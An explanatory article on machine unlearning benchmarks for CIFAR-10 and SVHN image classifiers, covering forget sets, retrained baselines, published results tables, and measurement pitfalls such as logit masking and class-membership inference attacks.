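# Machine unlearning benchmarks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN: forget sets, retrained models, scores and common errors

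## What an unlearning benchmark on small images tests

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015 for certain structured problems. According to *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023), Cao and Yang set a strict standard that, after a deletion, the system should give the same outputs as if the example had never been there. Most later work concerns deep neural networks, where that standard is much harder to meet and to check.

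Much of the testing of unlearning in image classifiers uses two small public datasets, CIFAR-10 (pictures of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). Researchers pick some of the training images and apply an unlearning method to a network trained on all of them. They then check how closely the result resembles a network that never trained on the chosen images, which is all that "forgetting" means in these benchmarks.

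### What unlearning is for

One motive for unlearning is legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the "right to be forgotten", lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, explain that a network trained on a record can still leak it after the stored copy is deleted. In a membership inference attack, an outsider uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. In a model inversion attack, the outsider reconstructs what a typical member of a class looks like. Graves and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts bankruptcy, where learning that someone's record was in the training data could expose that person's financial history. Chen, Wang and Huang (2021), in *Lightweight machine unlearning in neural network*, point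 to a similar right in the draft of China's Personal Information Protection Law, which lets people withdraw consent.

Unlearning also has uses unrelated to privacy, such as removing the influence of training data that is out of date, wrongly labelled, biased, or poisoned by someone who wants the model to misbehave. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, stress that a small amount of corrupted data can change how a model treats images it never trained on. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, put a small patch on a tenth of the training images and gave those images a false label. The resulting network returned the false label whenever the patch appeared. Further training without the poisoned images weakened this backdoor with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

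Kurmanji and colleagues distinguish three purposes of unlearning, each with its own criterion for success. When the purpose is to remove a bias, the model should get the forgotten examples wrong as often as possible, because their labels represent unwanted behaviour. When it is to remove mislabelled images, the model should no longer show the confusion they caused. When it is to meet a deletion request, the error on the forgotten examples should rise only as far as it would in a model that never trained on them, because an unusually high error on a person's photograph can reveal that it was removed.

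The usual CIFAR-10 and SVHN benchmark tests only how well a method handles deletion requests. Its forget sets contain ordinary images with correct labels, and its scores measure distance from a model trained without those images. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a method can remove the effects of poisoned or mislabelled data. Goel and colleagues observe that when images are removed at random, it is unclear which learned property to look for afterwards.

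### Exact and approximate unlearning

The sure way to remove an example's influence is to delete it and train a new model on the remaining data, which researchers call exact unlearning. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) credit Bourtoule and colleagues with an exact scheme that takes less computation. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and combines the models' answers. To delete an example, the owner retrains only the model whose part held it. The saving shrinks when deletions fall in many parts at once, and every part has to be large enough to train a decent model. The owner also has to set up the scheme before training starts.

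Approximate unlearning (some papers say inexact) adjusts the weights of the trained model, which are the numbers it learned in training, to get close to the model that retraining would have produced. This is usually fast, but for deep networks it rarely comes with a useful guarantee. Deep networks memorise details of particular examples, and the effect of any one example on the weights is very hard to trace. Without a proof that a method works, researchers have to rely on tests.

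According to Hayes and colleagues, most papers set three goals for an unlearning method. It should take less computation than retraining, produce a model similar to a retrained one, and keep accuracy on new images close to its previous level. Each goal is easy to reach by giving up another. Leaving the model unchanged takes no computation and preserves accuracy, but it doesn't remove the influence of the forgotten images. Resetting all the weights to random values removes that influence, but leaves the network unable to classify anything.

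### Three sets of images and three models

The forget set holds the training images whose influence the method should remove. The retain set holds all the other training images, and the test set holds images that none of the models trained on.

The original model is trained on the forget and retain sets together. The retrained model starts from fresh random weights and is trained on the retain set alone. An approximate method produces the unlearned model from the original model. The terms vary between papers. Jia and colleagues call the two sets the forgetting and remaining datasets, Goel and colleagues call the forget set the deletion set, and Chen and colleagues call the original model the initial model.

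An unlearned model's accuracy on the forgotten images is not enough to show whether their influence has been removed. A network that never trained on a particular photograph of a frog will often still label it "frog", because it trained on thousands of other frogs. The accuracy of a model retrained without the forgotten images measures how many of them a network can label correctly from general patterns alone. In the usual formal definition, an unlearning method succeeds when nobody can distinguish its results from those of retraining.

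### One run, from data split to results table

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten equal classes. In random-subset forgetting, researchers draw the forget set at random from all classes, commonly taking 10% of the training images, which leaves 5,000 to forget and 45,000 to retain. In class-wise forgetting, the forget set is every training image of one class, such as frogs, which gives the same split. Because the sizes are equal, the number of deleted images cannot explain why a method does well at one task and badly at the other. For class-wise forgetting, Jia and colleagues also leave the forgotten class out of the test set, which reduces it from 10,000 images to 9,000.

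The researchers then train the original model on all 50,000 images, often using ResNet-18 (an 18-layer network with shortcuts that carry signals past some layers). To get the retrained model, they train a new network the same way on only the 45,000 retained images.

Each unlearning method being compared then starts from the original model and uses the forget set, the retain set or both to produce an unlearned model. Nearly every method has settings to choose, such as the number of passes over the data and the size of each update.

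The researchers then measure all the models in the same way. They record accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, run a membership inference attack to see whether the forgotten images still look like training data, and time each method. Training is partly random, so they repeat the procedure with new random seeds, often with new forget sets as well, and report the mean and the spread.

Each row of the results table is a model and each column is a measure. The row labelled Retrain is the target. The other rows give the methods' scores, often with the gap to Retrain in brackets, and a last column may average those gaps. The best method has the smallest gaps, not necessarily the highest scores. Jia and colleagues warn that a higher unlearning accuracy, the share of the forget set that a model gets wrong, is not always better. A row for the untouched baseline, which is the original model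 scored as if an unlearning method had produced it, is also useful because it shows how good a score is possible without any unlearning.

### CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10 from part of a larger collection called 80 million tiny images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, and each has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The classes do not overlap. "Truck" covers only big trucks, and pickups are in neither the truck nor the automobile class. This separation is useful for class-wise forgetting because deleting a class should leave none of its images under another label.

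Netzer, Wang and colleagues built SVHN (Street View House Numbers) from street-level images of cities in various countries, as described in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*. They ran a detector to find possible house-number signs, then paid workers to screen the results and transcribe the digits. The single-digit version, cropped and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, has 73,257 training images and 26,032 test images in ten classes, 0 to 9. Another 531,131 "extra" training images are somewhat easier because the detector ran at a stricter setting. Adding them makes the training set about eight times as large, so an SVHN result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the training set included them.

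The digits are far from equally common. *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020) gives the shares, for 62,257 of the training images and for the whole test set:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 7% | 19% | 15% | 12% | 10% | 9% | 8% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| Test images | 7% | 20% | 16% | 11% | 10% | 9% | 8% | 8% | 6% | 6% |

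The full SVHN training set has roughly 14,000 images of the digit 1 and between 4,000 and 5,000 of the digit 9. Forgetting one class can therefore remove almost a fifth of the training data or little more than a twentieth, depending on the digit, whereas on CIFAR-10 it always removes a tenth. An average over SVHN digits thus mixes forget sets of very different sizes. Overall test accuracy also gives more weight to the common digits, with the 1s counting about three times as much as the 9s.

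SVHN's second quirk is that its official training and test sets come from different distributions, as *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) showed. The mismatch hardly affects classification, which may be why it went unnoticed, but it badly distorts the evaluation of models that generate images. The proposed remedy is to mix the two sets and split them again. The mismatch should not distort accuracy figures in an unlearning benchmark, but it might affect membership inference, because an attack that compares forgotten training images with test images could partly pick up the difference between the two sets. Running the same attack on the retrained model offers a check, since that model was trained on neither the forgotten images nor the test images.

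### Why the images are small

Nobody needs unlearning on CIFAR-10, because retraining is fast. Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the retained images in about 43 minutes. This makes it practical for a benchmark to compare an unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. Unlearning is needed most for models that are very expensive to train, such as GPT-4, for which Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 million. But retraining a model like that is also too expensive, so a benchmark would have nothing to compare the unlearned model with.

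Even so, the total training time can be long, because every forget set needs its own retrained model. Forgetting each of the ten classes in turn, with ten random seeds for each, takes 100 retrained models, or about 72 hours at 43 minutes per model. Stronger membership attacks require even more models. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set, so each image was in the training data of about 128 networks. They then applied an unlearning method to each network with 40 different forget sets, which produced 10,240 unlearned models.

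Kurmanji and colleagues found that earlier unlearning methods often became impractical as the training set and the model grew, a problem that a test on 50,000 tiny images can easily miss.

### The methods that recur in the tables

All the methods below start from the trained original model and differ mostly in which images they use and how they change the weights.

Fine-tuning (FT) continues training on the retain set for a few passes (epochs), in the hope that the weights lose information about the forget set as they change. Goel and colleagues proposed two variants that change only the last *k* layers, nearest the output. CF-k trains those layers further on the retain set, while EU-k resets them and trains them from scratch. Both leave the earlier layers unchanged, so any information those layers hold about the forgotten images remains. The l1-sparse method of Jia and colleagues fine-tunes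 with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes unimportant weights towards zero. In their trials, it worked best when the penalty started strong and weakened during the run.

Gradient ascent (GA) uses only the forget set. It changes the weights to raise the loss, a measure of error, on those images, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss. GA took about 20 seconds on CIFAR-10, but it does nothing to protect accuracy on the other images. NegGrad+ protects that accuracy by running ordinary training on the retain set in parallel with ascent on the forget set.

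Random relabelling (RL) trains the model briefly on the forgotten images with wrong labels. In their early version, Graves and colleagues give every image of a forgotten class a random incorrect label. For a scattered forget set, they replace each image with a few wrongly labelled copies. SalUn updates only the weights to which the loss on the forget set is most sensitive, typically by relabelling.

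Influence unlearning (IU) uses the curvature of the loss to estimate what the weights would have been without the forget set, then changes them directly, with no further training. Fisher forgetting (FF) adds random noise to the weights. It sets the amount with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's outputs on the retain set depend on each weight. Jia and colleagues found that IU took about 3 minutes and FF about 39, so FF saved almost no time over retraining. In class-wise forgetting, the original FF code also deletes the output for the forgotten class, while the other methods they compared keep all ten outputs, so the results are not fully comparable.

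SCRUB, from Kurmanji and colleagues, keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a "teacher" and adjusts a second copy, the "student". The student's output probabilities should match the teacher's on the retain set and move away from them on the forget set. Training minimises this quantity:

α × (average divergence from the teacher on the retain set) + γ × (average classification loss on the retain set) − (average divergence from the teacher on the forget set)

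The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and α and γ weight the two retain-set terms. The terms conflict, which makes training unstable, so SCRUB alternates an epoch on the forget set with an epoch on the retain set. It finishes with extra epochs on the retain set to repair any damage.

This procedure can push the error on the forget set very high, which helps when removing a bias but can let a membership attack identify the deleted images. A variant for privacy, SCRUB+R, saves the model after every epoch and measures the final model's error on held-out images with the same mix of classes as the forget set. It then rewinds to the saved version whose error on the forget set is closest to that held-out error. The held-out error substitutes for the retrained model's error, which would not be available in practice.

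## Forgetting a whole class

In class-wise forgetting, the forget set is every training image of one class. Researchers usually repeat the experiment with several classes and average the results, but the number of classes varies. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) covers each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn, with three random seeds, and *Deep Unlearning* (2023) also covers all ten. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) averages over five classes. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) uses only class 0, the airplanes.

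Results depend on which class is forgotten. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), the original model labels 97.9% of the test automobiles correctly but only 89.0% of the test cats. Networks retrained without one class reach between 94.64% (no frogs) and 96.44% (no cats) accuracy on test images of the other nine. Removing cats raises accuracy on the remaining classes by 1.16 percentage points over the original model, and removing dogs raises it by 0.93, presumably because networks often confuse the two animals. Each class therefore needs its own retrained model for comparison.

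### Different measurements under the same name

Jia and colleagues measure forget accuracy on the training images that the method had to forget, while Hatami and colleagues measure it on test images of the same class. *SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for running unlearning experiments, uses test images when the forget set is a class and training images when it is a random subset, which has no matching test images.

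Forget accuracy on training images can miss a failure to forget the class, because a network could learn wrong labels for 5,000 particular frogs and still recognise new ones. Test images would reveal this, but they cannot show whether the network still treats the deleted photographs differently from new ones. Before unlearning, Hsu and colleagues' model labels every training airplane correctly, while the model in *Source-Free Class Relearning* mislabels about 5% of test airplanes. After unlearning, the two measurements can be close. *Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports both for ImageNet, a much larger dataset, where SalUn's forget accuracy was 23.3% on training images and 21.3% on test images.

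Researchers also have to decide whether to keep the forgotten class in the test set. Jia and colleagues leave it out, and their retrained model scores 94.83% on the remaining nine classes. If the 1,000 test images of the forgotten class stayed in, the same model would get all of them wrong and score 0.9 × 94.83 = 85.3%. The untouched baseline would still score about 95%, so successful forgetting would look like a loss of ten points. Either convention works within a single table, but scores can't be compared between the two.

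"Retain accuracy" is ambiguous in the same way. Jia and colleagues use it for accuracy on the retained training images, where most models score close to 100%. Hatami and colleagues use it for accuracy on test images of the retained classes, which Jia and colleagues would report as test accuracy.

The last choice is whether to delete the output for the forgotten class, as the original code for Fisher forgetting (FF) does. A network without a "frog" output cannot predict "frog", so its forget accuracy is zero even if its remaining weights still hold information about frogs. Jia and colleagues report that their FF models still labelled about a fifth of the forgotten images correctly, which suggests that the models had all ten outputs during testing.

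### Why the retrained model scores 100

The retrained model is trained without the forgotten class, so it gets every image of that class wrong and its unlearning accuracy (UA) is 100%.

The network produces ten raw outputs, or logits, *z*₁ to *z*₁₀, and converts them to probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*₁₀)]

For an image with correct label *y*, training lowers the loss −log *p*ᵧ. The slope of this loss with respect to the frog output is *p*(frog) − 1 when the image shows a frog, and *p*(frog) when it shows anything else. Training moves each output against its slope, so frog images raise the frog output and all other images lower it. The retrained model's training set has no frogs, so no image raises that output, and the finished network almost never predicts "frog".

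Hatami and colleagues recorded a forget accuracy of 0.00 for every retrained model, across three network designs and four datasets. Researchers therefore know the target before training any network, and can design a method to reach it directly. If the forgotten class is frogs, for example, a score of zero shows that the retrained network never labels a frog correctly, but not how it responds to one otherwise. Even so, *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (2025) treats a forget accuracy of zero as evidence of complete forgetting.

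### The 2023 results on CIFAR-10

The table gives class-wise results for ResNet-18 from Jia and colleagues as a historical reference. Values are percentages, averaged over ten trials. The last column gives UA again, measured on networks they had first pruned by removing the smallest 95% of the weights.

| Model | UA | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | UA after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.83 | 100.00 |
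| Fine-tuning (FT) | 22.53 ± 8.16 | 99.87 | 94.31 | 73.64 ± 9.46 |
| Gradient ascent (GA) | 93.08 ± 2.29 | 92.60 | 86.64 | 98.09 ± 1.11 |
| Fisher forgetting (FF) | 79.93 ± 8.92 | 99.45 | 94.18 | 94.83 ± 4.29 |
| Influence unlearning (IU) | 87.82 ± 2.15 | 97.98 | 91.42 | 99.47 ± 0.15 |

FT kept its accuracy on the other classes but still classified more than three quarters of the forgotten images correctly. GA came closest to the target UA but lost eight points of test accuracy. Jia and colleagues report that their l1-sparse method scored 77 points higher than FT on UA, reaching about 100.

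The slope calculation suggests why FT does so little. The original model already gives retained images almost no probability of being frogs, so the slope on the frog output is close to zero and further training on those images barely changes that output. The l1 penalty keeps shrinking weights even when the network makes no errors that the ordinary loss would correct.

Later experiments show that FT's results depend heavily on its settings. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01 and got a UA of 0.09, which is almost no forgetting. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues ran FT for 20 epochs and reached a forget accuracy of zero, equivalent to a UA of 100, but accuracy on the retained classes fell to 85.60%, against 94.83% for retraining. These two results span almost the full range of UA, so the 22.53 in the table describes only one configuration of FT.

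### Zero forget accuracy from one subtraction

A model can reach a forget accuracy of zero without any unlearning. Subtracting a large constant, say 100, from the original model's frog output is enough. For example, if the outputs for a photograph of a frog are 9 for frog, 5 for bird and 4 for cat, with the others too low to matter, the probabilities are 97.6% frog, 1.8% bird and 0.7% cat. After the subtraction they are about 0% frog, 73% bird and 27% cat, so the network predicts "bird".

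Subtracting 100 from the frog logit leaves the other nine logits unchanged, so bird is still 2.7 times as likely as cat. Subtracting any large enough constant divides each remaining probability by 1 − *p*(frog), so that they again add up to one. The earlier layers are also unchanged and keep whatever they learned from frogs, and adding 100 back restores the original model.

The trick cannot lower accuracy on the nine retained classes either, and may raise it. If the network labelled a picture of a cat "cat", it still does. If it labelled the picture "frog", it now gives its second choice, which is sometimes right.

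Hatami and colleagues tested this shortcut under the name logit masking, which blocks the forgotten class when the network is in use. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the original model scored 84.80% on test images of the retained classes, the retrained model 85.96% and the masked model 86.82%. The retrained and masked models both had zero forget accuracy, so masking was within a point of retraining on both measures. SalUn also reached zero forget accuracy, but it scored 63.96% on the retained classes. Hatami and colleagues' own method, DAMP, edits weights throughout the network to remove directions specific to the forgotten class. On ResNet-18 it scored 86.20% on the retained classes, closer to the retrained model than masking was, but on a smaller five-layer network masking was closer. Their original ResNet-18 is about ten points less accurate than those in most other studies, so the exact gaps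 may not carry over, but the argument for why masking scores well does not depend on them.

Ordinary unlearning methods can do something similar without an explicit mask. The final layer adds a fixed number, called a bias, to each output. When Hatami and colleagues made their smaller network forget cats, several methods pushed the cat bias far below zero. In a separate experiment, changing only that bias could remove much of the forget accuracy. A low bias is not proof of a shortcut, since training without cats also pushes the cat output down. But forget accuracy can be equally low whether only the bias has dropped or the inner layers have changed as well.

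Masking the forgotten class's output may be enough when users see only the network's top answer. It does not meet a request to remove the data's influence, because anyone who has the weights can undo the mask. The other nine outputs also still show evidence of that influence.

### A test based on the neighbouring class

A network that never trained on automobiles still has to give a photograph of one some label, and it usually answers "truck", the class that looks most similar. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues turned this regularity into a test, the class membership inference attack (CMIA). For a network that has supposedly forgotten automobiles, it works as follows:

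1. Train a few networks from scratch without automobiles. The main experiments use three.
2. Record the truck output of a retrained network on test images of the nine retained classes. Fit a simple classifier that uses this single number to separate trucks from everything else.
3. Run the test automobiles through the same network and count the share that the classifier takes for trucks.
4. Do the same for the other eight retained classes and average over the retrained networks. The class with the highest share is the nearest neighbour, which for automobiles is truck.
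5. Fit a new truck classifier to the outputs of the unlearned model, and measure the share of automobiles that it takes for trucks.

A large gap between the two shares indicates that the model was once trained on automobiles. The share is called "CMIA accuracy", which is confusing because a low value exposes an unlearned model. The correct value is that of the retrained model.

The table gives results in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. SVD is the method from *Deep Unlearning*, and TREW is the remedy that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose.

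| Model | Automobiles taken for trucks | CMIA accuracy, average over ten classes | Accuracy on retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 90.10 | 95.27 | 94.83 |
| FT | 76.65 | 84.78 | 85.60 |
| SVD | 52.23 | 67.19 | 94.17 |
| Random relabelling (RL) | 35.18 | 49.21 | 84.74 |
| GA | 17.14 | 28.15 | 90.25 |
| l1-sparse | 10.95 | 14.19 | 93.21 |
| SCRUB | 9.74 | 10.24 | 91.07 |
| SalUn | 6.51 | 9.62 | 92.11 |
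| TREW | 83.63 | 95.82 | 94.28 |

SalUn does well on the usual measures, but its CMIA accuracy is only about a tenth of the retrained model's. Its forget accuracy is zero, it keeps 92% accuracy on the other classes, and it scores 96.33 on an ordinary membership test where the retrained model scores 100. The low CMIA accuracy is probably due partly to the training target. SalUn typically trains on random wrong labels, which encourages the network to spread automobiles over all nine other classes instead of concentrating them on one. GA only lowers the probability of the correct class and does not favor "truck" over "deer".

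FT had the worst UA in the 2023 table, but it comes closest to the retrained model among the older methods here. It trains the network only on retained images, so the network doesn't learn to treat automobiles in an unnatural way. However, this FT run lowered accuracy on the retained classes by nine points.

The attack also works when the attacker has less access. In a second experiment, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images in two and trained the model under attack on the first part. They gave the attacker only the second part, the test images and the model's output probabilities. The share was 83.1% for the single retrained network used for comparison, 66.8% for FT and 2.11% for SalUn.

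CMIA has been described as heuristic. It examines only one neighbouring class, so a model could match the retrained model's share for trucks and still differ from it on other classes. A large gap is good evidence that a method has not reproduced retraining, but a small gap is much weaker evidence that it has.

### Reweighting the remaining outputs

One repair is to train the unlearned model towards chosen outputs for forgotten images. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) takes the original model's probabilities, sets the forgotten class to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and trains the network to match the result. This target is the same distribution that the subtraction trick produces for each forgotten image.

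Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that rescaling the other classes' probabilities isn't enough to match a retrained model. When they trained towards the rescaled probabilities for automobiles, forget accuracy was zero and accuracy on retained classes was 94.35%, but CMIA accuracy was only 47.2, against 90.1 for the retrained model. Rescaling raises the probabilities of all the other classes in proportion, but in a retrained network the most similar classes gain more than their share.

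Their remedy, Tilted REWeighting (TREW), adds a correction for similarity. Write *r*(*y*) for the rescaled probability of class *y*, and *s*(*y*) for a score of how similar that class is to the forgotten one. The new target is

*q*(*y*) = *r*(*y*) × exp(β × *s*(*y*)) / (the sum of the same product over all remaining classes)

with *q* set to zero for the forgotten class. The similarity scores come from the final layer of the original model, where each class has its own vector of weights. Classes whose vectors point in similar directions get higher scores. The number β controls the strength of the tilt, and β = 0 gives plain rescaling. TREW then fine-tunes the original model for 10 epochs, using the tilted targets for forgotten images and the ordinary labels for retained ones.

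There is a mathematical reason for this formula. Many distributions over the remaining classes have the same average similarity to the forgotten class. Of these, the tilted one stays closest to the original model's probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also prove that a small positive β brings the target closer to the retrained model than plain rescaling does, provided that the retrained model leans towards similar classes, as it did in their experiments. The theory does not say which β is best, so they tried several when forgetting automobiles:

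| β | CMIA accuracy | Accuracy on retained classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.2 | 94.35 |
| 5 | 76.1 | 94.37 |
| 10 | 82.1 | 94.28 |
| 15 | 87.8 | 93.78 |
| 20 | 98.6 | 77.67 |
| Retrained model | 90.1 | 94.58 |

They chose β = 10 for all their experiments as a compromise between the two columns. They also describe the 98.6 at β = 20 as stronger protection, which is hard to accept because that value is 8.5 points above the retrained model's. An attacker could recognise the model because it predicts trucks too often.

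TREW does well on CMIA partly because its targets aim at the behaviour CMIA measures, so other attacks are a fairer test. A stronger attack learns to tell unlearned models from retrained ones. It was right 97.5% of the time for SalUn and 71% for TREW, which is a clear improvement but still above the 50% expected from guessing.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's 2025 dissertation, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, presents the same attack and remedy, calling them MIA-NN and TRW. Its headline gains are identical, so it does not count as independent confirmation.

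### Forgetting part of a class

The forget set can also be part of one class. Hsu and colleagues held back a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images for validation, which left 4,000 airplanes, and then removed 2,000 of those. The retrained model, which was still trained on the other 2,000, labelled 90.53% of the removed airplanes correctly (a UA of 9.47). Its accuracy on the whole test set was 93.30%.

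The right forget accuracy here is the retrained model's accuracy on the removed airplane photographs, which it never trained on. This is neither zero nor the overall test accuracy, because it depends on how hard airplanes are to recognise and how many the model did train on, in this case half as many as for any other class.

Removing only part of a class shifts the target accuracy less than removing all of it. If researchers removed 200 of the 5,000 dog images (class 5) from the training set, the retrained model would still have nearly as many dogs to learn from as the original. Its accuracy on the 200 removed images should be close to the original model's accuracy on unseen dogs, which was 91.4% in *Source-Free Class Relearning*. That model averaged 94.65% over all ten classes, so overall test accuracy would be about three points too high as a target. Small forget sets also give noisy results.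 When Hsu and colleagues removed 100 of 200 airplane images from a reduced dataset, the retrained model's UA was 8.33, with a standard deviation of 3.30 over three trials.

Masking fails badly in this setting. Blocking the airplane output would give a UA of 100 where the target is 9.47, and it would make the network wrong about every airplane in the test set. Hsu and colleagues ran the same methods on both tasks, which shows how differently methods can behave when only half the class has to go:

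| Model | UA, half of class 0 | Test accuracy | UA, all of class 0 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 94.76 | 0.00 | 94.71 |
| Retrain | 9.47 | 93.30 | 100.00 | 93.89 |
| GA | 61.37 | 85.98 | 93.60 | 88.60 |
| NegGrad+ | 14.00 | 92.02 | 57.19 | 94.30 |
| EU-k | 1.12 | 92.97 | 100.00 | 92.15 |
| SCRUB | 12.45 | 92.70 | 100.00 | 86.16 |

GA comes close to the retrained model when the whole class is forgotten but forgets far too much when only half of it is. EU-k, which retrains only the last layers, forgets too little in the half-class case. When the whole class is removed, its new layers are trained without any airplane labels, so it reaches a UA of 100 for the same reason as the retrained model. When half the class remains, the new layers learn the airplane label again, on top of frozen earlier layers that were trained on the removed photographs. The network then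 correctly classifies almost 99% of those photographs, compared with 90.53% for the retrained model.

The results are not entirely comparable across tasks, because Hsu and colleagues changed some settings between them. For example, they ran GA for one epoch on half the class and three on the whole class. They also tested only airplanes, with three trials per method.

### When the classes are unequal

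On SVHN, the size of a class-wise forget set depends on the digit, with 13,861 training images for the 1s but only 4,659 for the 9s. With batches of 128 images, one epoch of gradient ascent therefore takes 109 steps on the 1s and 37 on the 9s. A setting that suits one digit may damage the network or cause too little forgetting on another. Retraining without the 1s also uses fewer images (59,396) than retraining without the 9s (68,598).

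Keeping the forgotten class in the test set also distorts accuracy. A model retrained without the digit 1 would lose about 20 points, and one retrained without the digit 9 about 6, because 1s are more common in the test set. Leaving the class out avoids this, but the forget sets still differ in size. Removing an equal number of images of each digit would mean forgetting only part of the class for most digits, and the target UA would no longer be 100. If researchers keep the whole-class task, separate results for each digit, with the size of each forget set, are more informative than a single average.

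## Forgetting a random subset of images

*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) uses a parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, to vary the forget set on CIFAR-10 from class-wise to random-subset forgetting. The forget set always has 5,000 images. A fraction 1 − ρ comes from one class, and the rest comes from all the training images not yet picked. The forget set is a whole class at ρ = 0, which the paper treats as the easy case, and a random sample of the entire training set at ρ = 1, which it treats as the hard case.

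*Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely reason for the difference. Images of one class cluster tightly in the network's internal representation, while randomly drawn images are scattered among similar retained images. This makes it hard to change the network's answers on the forgotten images without also changing its answers on the retained images near them.

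### Drawing the forget set

Andreou and colleagues define a random forget set as a chosen share of the training set, rounded up to a whole number of images and sampled uniformly at random. A 10% forget set contains 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 7,326 for SVHN. Some researchers instead take the same share of every class. At 10%, this gives exactly 500 images per class for CIFAR-10, whereas a uniform draw gives about 500, with a standard deviation of 20. For SVHN, it gives about 1,386 images of the digit 1 and 466 of the digit 9.

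Taking equal shares of the forget set from each class hardly affects accuracy figures. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026), the original model's accuracy ranged from 78.3% on test images of cats to 96.2% on test images of automobiles. Even with differences that large, equal shares would reduce the sampling error of forget accuracy by less than 5%.

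Forget sets of around 10% of the training set are still common. *CUFG* (2025) removes 10% and 50% of CIFAR-10. *FaLW* (2026) removes from 10% to 50% of a version of CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, in which some classes are much larger than others. Li and colleagues remove 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues also remove 5,000, but they first set aside 10,000 training images for validation, so their forget set is 12.5% of the remaining images. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) has an example with 5%. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) removes only 100 random images from within a class. Its experiments include SVHN, where 100 images are about 0.14% of the training set.

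Fixing the random seed gives every method the same images to forget. Researchers also repeat the experiment with new draws to see how much the results depend on which images are forgotten. Jia and colleagues ran ten trials.

The software of Andreou and colleagues lets users set separate seeds for training, unlearning and evaluation. Their demonstration varied all the sources of randomness together over ten seeds. The forget set was 0.1% of a face photograph dataset, or 18 images, so each image accounts for 5.6 percentage points of forget accuracy. For one method, the gap in forget accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models had a standard deviation of 38 points. They note that this spread combines the effects of which images were drawn, the initial weights, the order of the data and the random steps inside the method. It therefore doesn't show how much the draw alone contributed.

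### What the retrained model gets right

A model retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training images still has about 4,500 frog images to learn from, so it labels most of the forgotten frog images correctly. It trained on neither the forgotten images nor the test images, so if both sets come from the same source, it should be about equally accurate on both.

Published results support this. The table shows retrained models' accuracy in percent. The *CUFG* values come from adding or subtracting the gaps that the paper lists beside each method's scores.

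| Source | Dataset and network | Share forgotten | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10% | 94.59 | 94.42 |
| Jia and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 10% | 92.87 | 92.80 |
| Jia and colleagues | SVHN, ResNet-18 | 10% | 95.11 | 95.54 |
| *CUFG* | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10% | 91.96 | 91.39 |
| *CUFG* | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50% | 88.09 | 87.81 |
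| Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 12.5% | 86.32 | 85.91 |

The two accuracies differ by no more than 0.6 points in every row, although test accuracy varies by almost ten points between the best and worst models. The target for a random subset therefore depends on the network and the training recipe, so researchers have to measure it each time.

The retrained model's test accuracy also depends on the size of the forget set. When *CUFG* removes half of the training data instead of a tenth, the retrained model loses 3.6 points of test accuracy because it has far fewer images to learn from. An unlearning method that kept all of the original model's accuracy would then be too accurate to match the retrained model.

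In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed 5,000 random images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, and retrained. A strong membership inference attack worked almost exactly as well on the remaining images as it had before the removal.

### Why zero is the wrong target

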